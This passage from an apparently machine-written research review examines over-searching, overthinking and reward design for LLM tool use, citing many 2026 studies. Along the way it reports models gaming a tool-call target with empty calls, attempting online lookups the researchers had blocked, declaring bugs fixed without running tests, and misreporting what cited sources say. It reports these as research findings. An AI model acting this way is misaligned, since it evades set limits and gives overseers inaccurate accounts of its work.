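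Soni's prompt told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, which probably explains much of their restraint. The test also allowed only one round of calls before the answer, so it couldn't show whether a model would keep searching after it had enough information. A model that skipped a call and relied on a correct memory still failed, because Soni made the tools return values that differed from what a model was likely to remember. But the prompt had told it to use the tool, so a model with a strong urge to collect information would have had good reason to call it.

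Stronger models also skip calls when the missing information is about the user. Qian and colleagues gave models requests that each lacked two to four details, along with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-4o asked 1.2 questions on average and recovered 41% of the most important details. A seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained to judge when it needed a tool asked 3.6 and recovered 74%.

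Confidence is a plausible explanation. In a test of whether models find the tools available to them, *Lomekwi* (2026) reports that small models try the tools because they have to and large ones try them as a hedge. Mid-sized models often stop looking and attempt a task they can't do alone. The evidence for overconfidence comes from call counts and sample transcripts, not from manipulating the models' confidence directly. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and Qwen3-8B often made no call on problems they almost never solved unaided.

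The harm from skipping a search depends on the question. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models for lists of facts, such as the release years of five books. In one version, the models could answer each item themselves or delegate it to a second copy of themselves that could search. They answered 21% of the items from memory, sometimes incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave 2021 as the release year of a 2018 novel. But models that had to delegate every item were only 2 or 3 points more accurate on average, so most decisions to rely on memory did little harm.

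### Longer searches by newer models

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but several examine their recent predecessors on tasks that need more than one search. In such tasks, repeated queries are the easiest sign of waste to recognise. Stojanovska and colleagues compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item and found that in 9% of them the second query repeated the first with slightly different wording. For example, GPT-OSS-120B searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey".

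GPT-5 repeated itself in 8% of pairs when it searched directly and in 19% when it delegated. It often delegated the same task again after getting a reply, in up to 54% of cases for older GDP figures. Across the four models, a correct reply led to a second request 6.4% of the time for older facts and 8.8% for recent ones. Some of this may be reasonable checking, because the delegating model sees only the final reply, without the evidence behind it, and can't tell a well-supported answer from a guess.

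*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on long research questions and found that redundant queries were the clearest behavioural predictor of failure. GPT-OSS-120B made the most searches and changed direction on nearly half its moves, but it was the least successful at finding what it needed. A difficult question could cause both the repeats and the failure, so the correlation doesn't establish that repeating a query makes an agent fail. Some repeats are retries after the search tool rejected a malformed call. Excluding these rejected calls reduced one agent's share of repeats to 1.5%.

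The total number of searches predicts less, because a long search can be thorough or aimless. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly with 27 consecutive rounds of searching, while GLM 5.1 needed fewer rounds because it sent several queries at once.

*AutoSearch* (2026) fixed the number of searches in advance instead of letting the model choose. On simple factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B nearly reached its best performance after one search. On questions that required linking facts, its performance improved up to three searches and then declined. Because every question got the same number of searches, it is less likely that long searches fail only because models search more on hard questions.

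More thinking sometimes leads a model to use up its tool budget. In one test in *DeepStress* (2026), the small reasoning model GPT-5-nano answered 82.8% of questions correctly at medium effort and 79.0% at high effort, though the margins of error overlap. The share of questions on which it exceeded its tool budget rose from 0.2% to 5.0%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. At high effort, the model more often kept calling tools until it had no room left to answer, but its reasoning doesn't seem to have gotten worse.

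*Sophrosyne* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from a database and can look up how each table is organised. The agents inspected up to 65% more tables than the reference solution used, and raising reasoning effort to its highest setting barely changed this. Some of the extra inspections may have been necessary, because an agent may have to inspect a table to learn that it isn't relevant. Even so, the researchers link the extra exploration to mistakes in the agents' final queries.

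The most extreme cases are research reports that draw on dozens or hundreds of tool calls. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on tool calls from two to 150 and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so the models were finding suitable sources but misreporting what was in them.

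Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more ambitious claims that are harder to support. Their test measures citations and doesn't establish that the reports' conclusions got worse. They also limited tool calls and told the agents to search to a minimum depth, so the results don't show how far either model would have searched by itself.

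## Overthinking on easy problems compared with over-searching

A reasoning model can also waste effort without calling any tool. Overthinking resembles over-searching in that the model keeps reasoning after this has stopped improving the answer. The comparison bears on instrumental convergence because a model that overthinks gathers no outside information. If overthinking and over-searching are one tendency, models may search too much mainly because they do too much of everything, rather than because information is useful.

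### Thirteen solutions to one sum

In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues published the first systematic study of overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in which they asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. The reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, had the answer after 39 tokens, then wrote another 862 in which it solved the problem twelve more times. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

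Chen and colleagues gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary school to high-school competitions. A separate model split each response into "solutions", meaning parts that state an answer. Among responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote more solutions for easier problems. On the competition set, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, although it used more tokens in total on harder problems.

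Chen and colleagues count every token after the first right answer as inefficient, which is another standard based on hindsight. In up to 8% of cases the model reached the right answer only after its first solution, so a second solution was sometimes worth writing. But the second often used the same method as the first, which makes it a poor check. Retraining gives better evidence of waste. When the researchers trained QwQ on trimmed versions of its own responses, its answers to the competition problems became 48.6% shorter and stayed about as accurate.

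### Scoring too much and too little thought together

A model could avoid overthinking by never thinking at all. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, therefore tested 33 models on both easy and hard questions. The easy ones include converting the length of a steel rod from metres to centimetres. A correct answer to an easy question earns 1 − *k*/1000, where *k* is the number of thinking tokens, and earns nothing from 1,000 tokens on. Hard questions, mostly puzzles and competition mathematics, earn credit for accuracy alone. The combined score is

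combined = 2 × easy × hard ÷ (easy + hard)

which stays low if either part is low.

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Accuracy, easy | Score, easy | Accuracy, hard | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
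| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

Thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by 1.4 points on easy questions and by 37 on hard ones. The gain on easy questions is small partly because the researchers kept only general questions that a non-thinking model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The ranking also depends on the token cutoff. At 10,000 tokens, Qwen3 with thinking on would have scored about 82 on easy questions and about 66 combined, not far behind GPT-OSS-120B.

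Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the models' thinking by about 42 tokens, so they seem to judge difficulty partly by how a question looks. Attempts to reduce overthinking often caused underthinking. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six combinations of a model and a training method meant to shorten reasoning, and five lowered accuracy on the hard questions, by up to 13 points.

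In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought from six open models roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.0 points below the peak. On competition mathematics, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

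Some of that fall in accuracy is probably noise, because the peak is the highest of many rough estimates. An average chain of about 8,300 tokens has about 33 cuts. If a model's true accuracy were 70% at every cut, the highest of the 33 estimates would still average about 92%, and accuracy would seem to fall by 22 points. This error is small when a model is nearly always right and large when its answers vary, which fits the pattern across subjects. The redundancy on the easier mathematics is therefore well supported, but the harm on the science questions is less so.

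In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, which leaves a right answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. They made five models that reason about images give an answer after every reasoning step. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. This gain could include lucky guesses, because the model has a chance to guess right at every step. Counting the fewest searches that lead to a right answer has the same problem. But harmful overthinking affected 24% of free-form questions and only 11% of multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of it. Common early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

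### The value of a computation

The theory of when to stop thinking is older than language models. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thought as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the resources used. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value.

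*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to chains of thought. For a single step *c*, the value is

value(*c*) = Σ P(*b′* | *c*) × [ max over *a* of EU(*a* | *b′*) ] − max over *a* of EU(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *b′* is what it might believe after the step, and *a* is an answer it could give. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a model is 90% sure of its answer to a long multiplication. Recalculating takes effort valued at 0.02, would correct 80% of errors and would never change a right answer to a wrong one. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, for a net value of 0.06. If the results agree, the chance of error falls to about 2%. Another equally good check would then gain only 0.017, which is less than 0.02, so the model should stop. For 2 + 3, even the first check isn't worth the effort.

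If *b′* is the agent's belief after a search instead of a thought, the formula gives the value of the information minus the value of the resources used to get it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws on Howard's theory in this way, treating the result of thinking as internal information. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so practical methods often estimate only the value of the next one. This has the same weakness as judging searches one at a time.

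The analogy between overthinking and over-searching is limited because thinking only works out the consequences of information the model already has. The ideal agent in Good's proof has already worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so it gains nothing from thinking, but it can still gain from gathering new information. A real model may recall a half-remembered birthplace by thinking, but it can't recall one it never learned. When it checks a calculation, the check also tends to share the original's flaws, so two calculations that agree are weaker evidence than two independent sources that agree.

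Overthinking and over-searching also differ in their side effects. Thinking uses only computing power and time, and *Learning to select computations* defines computations as having no external effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that a single tool call may both return information and act on the environment. An extra call can change a file, for example, and even a plain search reveals the query to whoever runs the search engine.

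*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats thinking and tool calls as substitute inputs, each with its own price, so a model that economises should use more of whichever is cheaper. Both also draw on one limited token budget, as *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) notes. In theory, then, thinking and searching can grow together when neither has a price, and one can replace the other when effort is limited.

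### More effort, more searches

Many developers let users choose how much effort a model makes, and models usually search more at higher settings. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of deep research agents, GPT-OSS-20B went from about 2 searches per question at low effort to about 24 at high effort. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports a similar rise, from roughly 2 to more than 26. The extra searches were useful, since accuracy rose from 13% to 35% in the first test and from 15% to 36% in the second. In *DeepStress*, agents built on GPT models also searched much more at high effort, and generally searched even more when the researchers made the documents worse.

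*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) isolates unnecessary effort by looking at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. On software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, higher effort raised the average number of model calls per task from 14.7 to 28.4. A model call is one turn in which the model thinks and usually acts. Across a matched set of repairs, whether solved or not, the model also tried to look up an existing solution online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort, even though the researchers had blocked such lookups. Each task ran only once per setting, so the individual figures are rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

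These results don't establish that longer thinking causes more searching, because the effort setting may control both directly. Sun, Kwon and colleagues report that Kimi K3's developers trained it with a penalty for exceeding a token budget that covers both its reasoning and the arguments of its tool calls. Raising such a budget would increase both, even if neither affected the other. The same doubt applies to Xie and colleagues' finding that o4-mini used more tokens and searches at higher reasoning effort.

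A change in tool use after training in reasoning alone would be stronger evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha et al., 2025) reports such a change in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics without any tools. As its mathematics improved, the model more often responded to requests it couldn't fulfil by inventing a tool or misusing an irrelevant one. A second experiment trained the same model to use tools, with or without thinking first. When no tool was available, the original model invented one for 34.8% of requests, compared with 41.4% after training without thinking and 90.2% after training with it.

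The second result has a confound, because the version that thought first also learned its training task much better, so training may have changed it more. The experiments suggest that training a model to reason can make it more ready to act, but they don't show that it becomes more ready to gather evidence, since an invented tool returns no information.

### When thinking replaces looking

Switching thinking off can also lengthen a task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting. The runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much. Together with Sol's results, this suggests that the number of steps may fall at first as thinking increases and then rise again, though Sol and Luna are different models.

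In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define overthinking as an agent's preference for its own predictions over feedback from its environment, not as redundant reasoning. Such an agent might plan at length without acting, issue several dependent actions without waiting for the first result, or declare a bug fixed without running the test. The researchers used a language model to score about 4,000 attempts at software repairs for overthinking, from 0 to 10. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

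An agent with a high score on this scale gathers too little information, which is the opposite of over-searching. The score doesn't track the length of the reasoning, since OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 at low effort and 2.4 at high effort. The interface caused part of the problem. When the researchers let o1 use its built-in format for tool calls, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

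Thinking can also usefully replace tool calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve problems with a code interpreter. The strongest models thought longer before each call and made fewer calls, of which more than 70% succeeded. This is a correlation, and better models may simply need fewer attempts. Another model, already trained to write long chains of thought, rarely called the interpreter at first. Its calls fell to almost none during further training, although Yu and colleagues gave it a small bonus for each call.

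*AdaTIR* (2026) describes a training method that adapts tool use to problem difficulty. On grade-school mathematics, it cut tool calls from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem while accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The trained model also did better when the researchers allowed no calls, so it had evidently learned to do more of the work itself.

Asking a model to think before it calls a tool is a cruder method. Sun, Liu and colleagues told models to use tools sparingly and to reason first about whether they needed one. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 6.6 points on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones for each tool call per task that it cut. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9% when it had to reason first, because it described the calls it planned to make but never made them.

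Instructions can also increase tool use. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) warns that excessive thinking can lead agents to skip checks. Its remedy for Claude models was to set a target such as "make 50+ tool calls", which moved them from reasoning towards testing their ideas. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the target.

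### One tendency or two

These results may differ largely because thinking can replace some tool calls but not others. A model can often do a calculation without running code, so more thinking can mean fewer calls. But thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned, and thinking about a research question may even suggest more things to look up. Yu and colleagues similarly observe that models with long chains of thought avoid tools on reasoning problems but use search engines when they lack knowledge. The agents that Cuadron and colleagues studied are an exception, because they replaced test results with predictions even where prediction was a poor substitute.

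Overthinking and over-searching could still plausibly share a cause, since an outcome-only reward penalises neither extra reasoning nor extra searches. But overthinking easy sums is only weak evidence that a model also over-searches. If the model is thinking in order to avoid a tool call, the overthinking may even be evidence against over-searching. Penalising only tool calls may lengthen chains of thought, so developers need to measure both tool calls and reasoning length.

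Changing the penalties on searching and thinking one at a time would help separate the explanations. If a model simply does too much of everything, penalizing searches should make it search less without making it think longer. If it treats searching and thinking as substitutes, it should think more as it searches less, at least on questions it can answer by thinking. A model that switched this way would be treating search as an instrumental subgoal.

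## Whether training rewards gathering more than a question needs

Training could lead a model to gather too much information in three ways. It could fail to penalise extra tool calls, reinforce calls that help only slightly, or directly reward the model for using a tool.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If training only lacks a penalty for needless tool calls, those calls should persist but not become more frequent. If training reinforces slightly helpful calls, calls should increase mainly on questions where they help. If developers reward calls directly, calls should increase even on questions the model can already answer.

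### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right six times. Under an outcome-only reward, each correct attempt has an advantage (its score relative to the rest of the group) of about +0.58, whether it made one tool call or five, and each wrong attempt has one of about −1.73.

Now suppose that three of the correct attempts made one call and three made five, and that each correct attempt loses 0.05 per call.

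| Attempt | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, one call | 1 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.83 |
| Correct, five calls | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.69 |

Training still reinforces the attempts with five calls, because they scored higher than the wrong ones, but it reinforces the attempts with one call almost three times as much.

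Under the penalty, extra calls still increase the average reward if they improve accuracy enough. If the model is right 75% of the time with one call, its average reward is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. With five calls, it must be right more than 95% of the time to earn a higher average.

If all eight attempts are correct, an outcome-only reward gives the model no training signal, so any needless calls go uncorrected. With the penalty, the attempts' rewards differ only because of the number of calls. If four attempts made one call and four made five, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, these figures would be almost the same if the penalty were a hundred times smaller. Even a tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect on questions the model always gets right.

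### When an outcome-only reward increases tool use

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a condition for tool use to grow under an outcome-only reward. In their idealised model of training, each possible attempt at a question becomes more likely if it scores above the average and less likely if it scores below. It follows that

rate of change of *I* = *I* × (1 − *I*) × (*C* − *D*)

where *I* is the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* is the accuracy of those attempts, and *D* is the accuracy of attempts without a tool. If half the attempts use a tool and are right 90% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time, *I* grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If both kinds are equally accurate, *I* stays where it is. By the same reasoning, the average number of calls rises only if correct attempts at the question contain more calls than wrong ones.

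The lack of a penalty for needless tool calls lets them persist but doesn't by itself make them more frequent. They could become more frequent if they tend to occur alongside something useful, such as more careful reasoning, because a reward for the final answer reinforces both.

Training on some questions could also lead to needless calls on others. The equation leaves this out because it treats each question separately, whereas training adjusts a single set of weights for all questions. A model may learn to search on hard questions, where searching helps, and then also search on easy ones. If it gets the easy ones right every time, an outcome-only reward does not discourage the extra searches.

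### Training runs in which calls rose

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They first trained the models on worked examples, then used RLVR with a reward based only on the outcome and a limit of 16 calls. On 60 competition problems, the seven-billion-parameter (7B) model's average rose from 2.2 calls to 6.8.

This was more than the researchers' estimate of the most calls a correct solution needs. They based the estimate on the largest numbers of calls in correct attempts by the model before RLVR. The estimate may be too low, because the earlier model solved fewer problems, and the ones it couldn't solve may need more calls.

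Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. The table compares the original models with the same models after outcome-only training and after training with the penalty. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems, and the AIME is the high-school competition.

| Model and test | Calls per problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, GSM8K | 1.5 → 2.2 → 0.3 | 60.7% → 92.3% → 92.4% |
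| 7B, AIME 2024 | 1.4 → 4.5 → 2.3 | 10.4% → 40.0% → 35.8% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 1.5 → 8.6 → 2.5 | 2.9% → 23.3% → 24.2% |
| 32B, GSM8K | 1.0 → 0.5 → 0.1 | 91.4% → 94.1% → 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 1.4 → 3.2 → 1.5 | 23.3% → 56.9% → 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 1.4 → 4.1 → 1.7 | 15.0% → 54.7% → 53.3% |

Outcome-only training halved the 32B model's calls on the easy problems and more than doubled them on the hard ones, where its accuracy rose by 34 and 40 points. This looks more like learning where code helps than learning to call tools indiscriminately. The 7B model's calls rose on both kinds of problem.

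Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty cut calls by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, though the figures in the table give about 58% for the larger model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by less than a point for the larger one. The largest single loss, 4.2 points on AIME 2024, is little more than one problem out of 30.

Most of the calls the penalty removed were therefore unnecessary for accuracy. But the experiment doesn't show that the lack of a penalty caused the rise in calls, because a penalty would reduce calls whatever had caused them.

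The researchers also raised the group size in the penalised run from their usual 16 attempts per problem to 32. In a separate comparison, models trained with groups of 8, 16 and 32 all averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 calls, so group size alone probably didn't cause the drop.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that all of this concerns code on mathematics problems, which a model can often solve by thinking instead. Tang and colleagues found a similar rise with search. Early in their outcome-only training run, by step 50, the share of attempts without a search had fallen to almost zero, although the share of questions the model could answer without searching grew as training went on. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%.

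### Rewards for using a tool

Developers sometimes reward tool calls directly, because a model that uses a tool badly gets little benefit from it and may never learn to use it if only outcomes are rewarded. R1-Searcher's developers first rewarded the model for searching at all, and only later for answering correctly. This doesn't seem to have caused lasting over-searching, since R1-Searcher tended to search too little in *Search Wisely*'s tests.

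Similar rewards are common in visual reasoning, where a model can use tools to zoom into an image or rotate it. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, criticise several earlier methods for encouraging any tool call, well timed or not.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, or 1.5 if the model used a tool. In a group with three correct attempts that used a tool, three correct attempts that didn't, and two wrong ones, the advantages are about +0.96, +0.11 and −1.61. If all eight attempts are correct and half used a tool, the advantages are +1 with the tool and −1 without it. Training would discourage the model from answering without the tool on the questions where it doesn't need help.

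Rewards like these haven't reliably produced many tool calls. Dong and colleagues say that models trained with either an outcome-only reward or general encouragement often make fewer than one call per question. A bonus for using a tool at least once doesn't reward a second call. One of Yu and colleagues' models almost stopped using its code interpreter, even though it received a small bonus for each call.

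Dong and colleagues instead reward correct calls. For a zoom, the reward depends on how well the chosen area overlaps the part of the image that matters, and missing some of that part counts ten times as heavily as including irrelevant surroundings. Half of the reward depends on the best call in the attempt, so an extra zoom can raise this half but never lower it. The other half depends on the image the model cites in its answer.

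A second stage drops the tool rewards and scores only the answer and its format. The models typically call tools more often as this stage proceeds. But when the researchers rewarded tool use and correct answers together from the start, the models often reverted to reasoning in text alone.

### The same reward can reduce tool use

Hu, Lee and colleagues tested how much the effect of an outcome-only reward depends on the examples a model learns from first. They trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model that could zoom into images and run code, each on a different set of 2,000 worked examples. All three sets had about the same total length and included the same 500 examples without tools. Each of the other solutions made one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third.

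All three versions then received the same outcome-only training on the same questions. The table shows results on five sets of test questions before and after that training. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model had access to its tools.

| Calls in the worked examples | Answers that used a tool | Accuracy with tools | Effect of tool access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
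| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | −0.3 → 0.0 |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | −14.7 → −2.9 |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | −20.1 → −2.7 |

Tools made the second and third versions much less accurate at first, and reinforcement learning taught both to use tools less. This fits the condition in the equation. The version that started with one-call examples used a tool on three quarters of the questions, even though tool access made no difference to its overall accuracy. This is good evidence that calls with no net benefit can persist when nothing penalises them, although calls that helped on some questions and hurt on others could also produce a net effect of zero.

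Hu, Lee and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the amount of reasoning before each call. The one-call examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before a call, compared with 161 in the examples with four or more calls. To test this, they deleted about half of the reasoning before each call from one set of examples and left the calls and answers unchanged. Accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 67.9% to 65.9%.

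Narrowing the set with four or more calls to the examples with the most reasoning per call raised final accuracy from 66.2% to 69.8%. Tool access then added 1.2 points instead of subtracting 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths reached 68.4%, so selecting for reasoning per call explains only part of the gain.

Tool use can also rise alongside a real benefit. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on the final answer. Its calculator calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose from 35.8% to 56.6%. A version trained for the same number of steps without a calculator reached 50.6%.

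Xu and Wang conclude that reinforcement learning encourages calls when they are useful. Their comparison is good evidence that having a calculator helps overall, but they didn't test individual calls. In one of their examples, the model has to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It works out that 99 − 11 = 88, 48 − 46 = 2 and 88 ÷ 2 = 44, then enters the whole calculation into the calculator before answering. The check could have caught a mistake, but it didn't change the answer. The model may have picked up this habit from its worked examples, because the researchers had added a confirming call to examples that were already correct.

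### How a penalty causes under-searching

A penalty on tool calls can also remove calls the model needs. Tang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on searches led to lower accuracy than an outcome-only reward. The number of searches fell sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250. They conclude that the model learned to avoid searching whether or not it needed the evidence.

The calculation for eight correct attempts suggests one way this could happen. On easy questions, even a small penalty strongly favours attempts with fewer calls. If the model carries this habit over to harder questions, it will skip searches that would have changed its answer.

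If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, it can teach a model to give up. When all eight attempts at a hard question fail, the one that stopped earliest gets the highest reward. Zeng et al. and Tang et al. avoid this by penalising calls only when the final answer is correct.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. A model that is still bad at searching gains little from it, so even a modest penalty can outweigh the benefit. The factor *I* × (1 − *I*) in the equation for tool use explains why this avoidance is hard to reverse. If the model searches in only 1% of attempts, searching becomes more common very slowly even if it would greatly improve accuracy, and if the model never searches, training has no successful searches to reinforce.

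This may be why a flat penalty worked for Zeng and colleagues but failed for Tang and colleagues. The mathematics models had already learned to use their interpreter and could replace more of their calls with reasoning than a search model can.

### Comparing attempts with the shortest correct one

Researchers have therefore tried to penalise only the calls that a question doesn't need. An early example, *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for both correct answers and efficient tool use. It compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question, as Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE-PO*.

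This standard becomes stricter as the model's attempts get shorter. It also depends on luck, since one correct guess without a search lowers it to zero calls.

Ye and colleagues retrained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with OTC. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that need several kinds of tools, calls fell by 39% to 50%, and success rates stayed within a percentage point of the original models. But on HotpotQA, where questions require linking facts, the smallest model's tool calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. The largest model's calls dropped to 0.01 per attempt after step 300 of training, so the researchers had to test an earlier version. *AdaTIR* also reports that OTC made a small model less accurate, by 14.2% in one comparison.

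### Rewarding each step

In *HiPRAG*, Wu and colleagues reward good decisions within an attempt. If the answer is correct and in the right format, the reward is

reward = 1 + *b* × (good steps ÷ all steps)

where *b* is the size of the bonus. A good step is one that the *HiPRAG* tests count as neither over-searching nor under-searching. The bonus therefore falls if the model skips a search and makes a mistake as a result. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model can't make up for them by searching efficiently.

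Suppose *b* is 0.4 and an attempt has four steps, one of which is a needless search. The reward is 1.30. Dropping the search raises the reward to 1.40, but keeping it and adding a trivial correct step also raises the reward, to 1.32, so the formula gives some reward for padding.

Wu and colleagues report that this training reduced the share of needless searches from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%. The 7B model averaged 67.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for *Search-R1*. Skipped searches remained a problem, since 29.0% of the steps without a search were wrong even in the best case.

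This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' test, in which a *HiPRAG* model searched on every question it could have answered from memory. Both findings could be accurate, because Wu and colleagues test whether the model can answer each query, while Tang and colleagues test whether it can answer the whole question. A model might know who directed a film and still write a query that it can't answer by itself, such as a string of keywords. The search would then count as necessary under Wu and colleagues' test but unnecessary under Tang and colleagues' test.

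Sun, Wu and Mao replaced the verdict on each step with their estimate of how much a search improves reliability. Compared with *HiPRAG*, their model made 20.9% fewer searches on questions about a single fact and 6.6% more on questions that link several facts. Average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.3%. The extra searches on linked questions suggest that the *HiPRAG* model had searched too little on some questions as well as too much on others.

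### Testing what the model knows during training

The *SAAS* method, which Tang and colleagues published in May 2026, repeatedly tests which questions the model can answer without searching:

1. The model attempts each question several times with search and several times without it.
2. If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search on that question carries a penalty.
3. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt.
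4. In all other cases, searches carry no penalty.

The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, and only after outcome-only training has stopped improving the model. By then the model has learned how to search, so the penalties are less likely to stop it from learning.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, a 7B model trained this way made 0.97 searches per question and got 48.7% right on average. The *HiPRAG* model made 2.19 searches and got 49.8% right, and the *Search-R1* model made 1.25 and got 42.9% right. The gap with *HiPRAG* was larger on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, where the model got 47.8% right and *HiPRAG* got 56.0%. Some of the searches that *SAAS* removed were therefore probably useful.

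With a smaller model, applying the penalties from the start reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Classifying the questions only once, before training, reduced it to 42.8%. The second comparison is less convincing, because changing the required number of correct attempts from two to one, three or four also reduced accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A method that sensitive to an arbitrary threshold may vary a lot from run to run.

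### Setting a budget for each task

Ye and colleagues avoid a moving standard by fixing a budget for each task before training. A judge model takes a successful attempt, reduces it to the essential steps and counts them. In the version without a user-selected effort level, a correct answer then earns

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − *u*)

where *u* is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the model didn't find. Repeated calls count twice. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the reward always stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

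With a budget of three calls, a correct attempt that finds all the evidence earns 1.16 with two calls, 1.00 with three and 0.62 with six. A correct guess without any calls finds none of the evidence, so *u* is 1 and the reward is 1.00, the same as for a correct attempt that finds all the evidence using its whole budget. This reduces the incentive to stop searching altogether. Wrong answers earn partial credit for the evidence they found. The researchers also add the original successful attempt to every group, so training still has a good example if all the model's own attempts fail.

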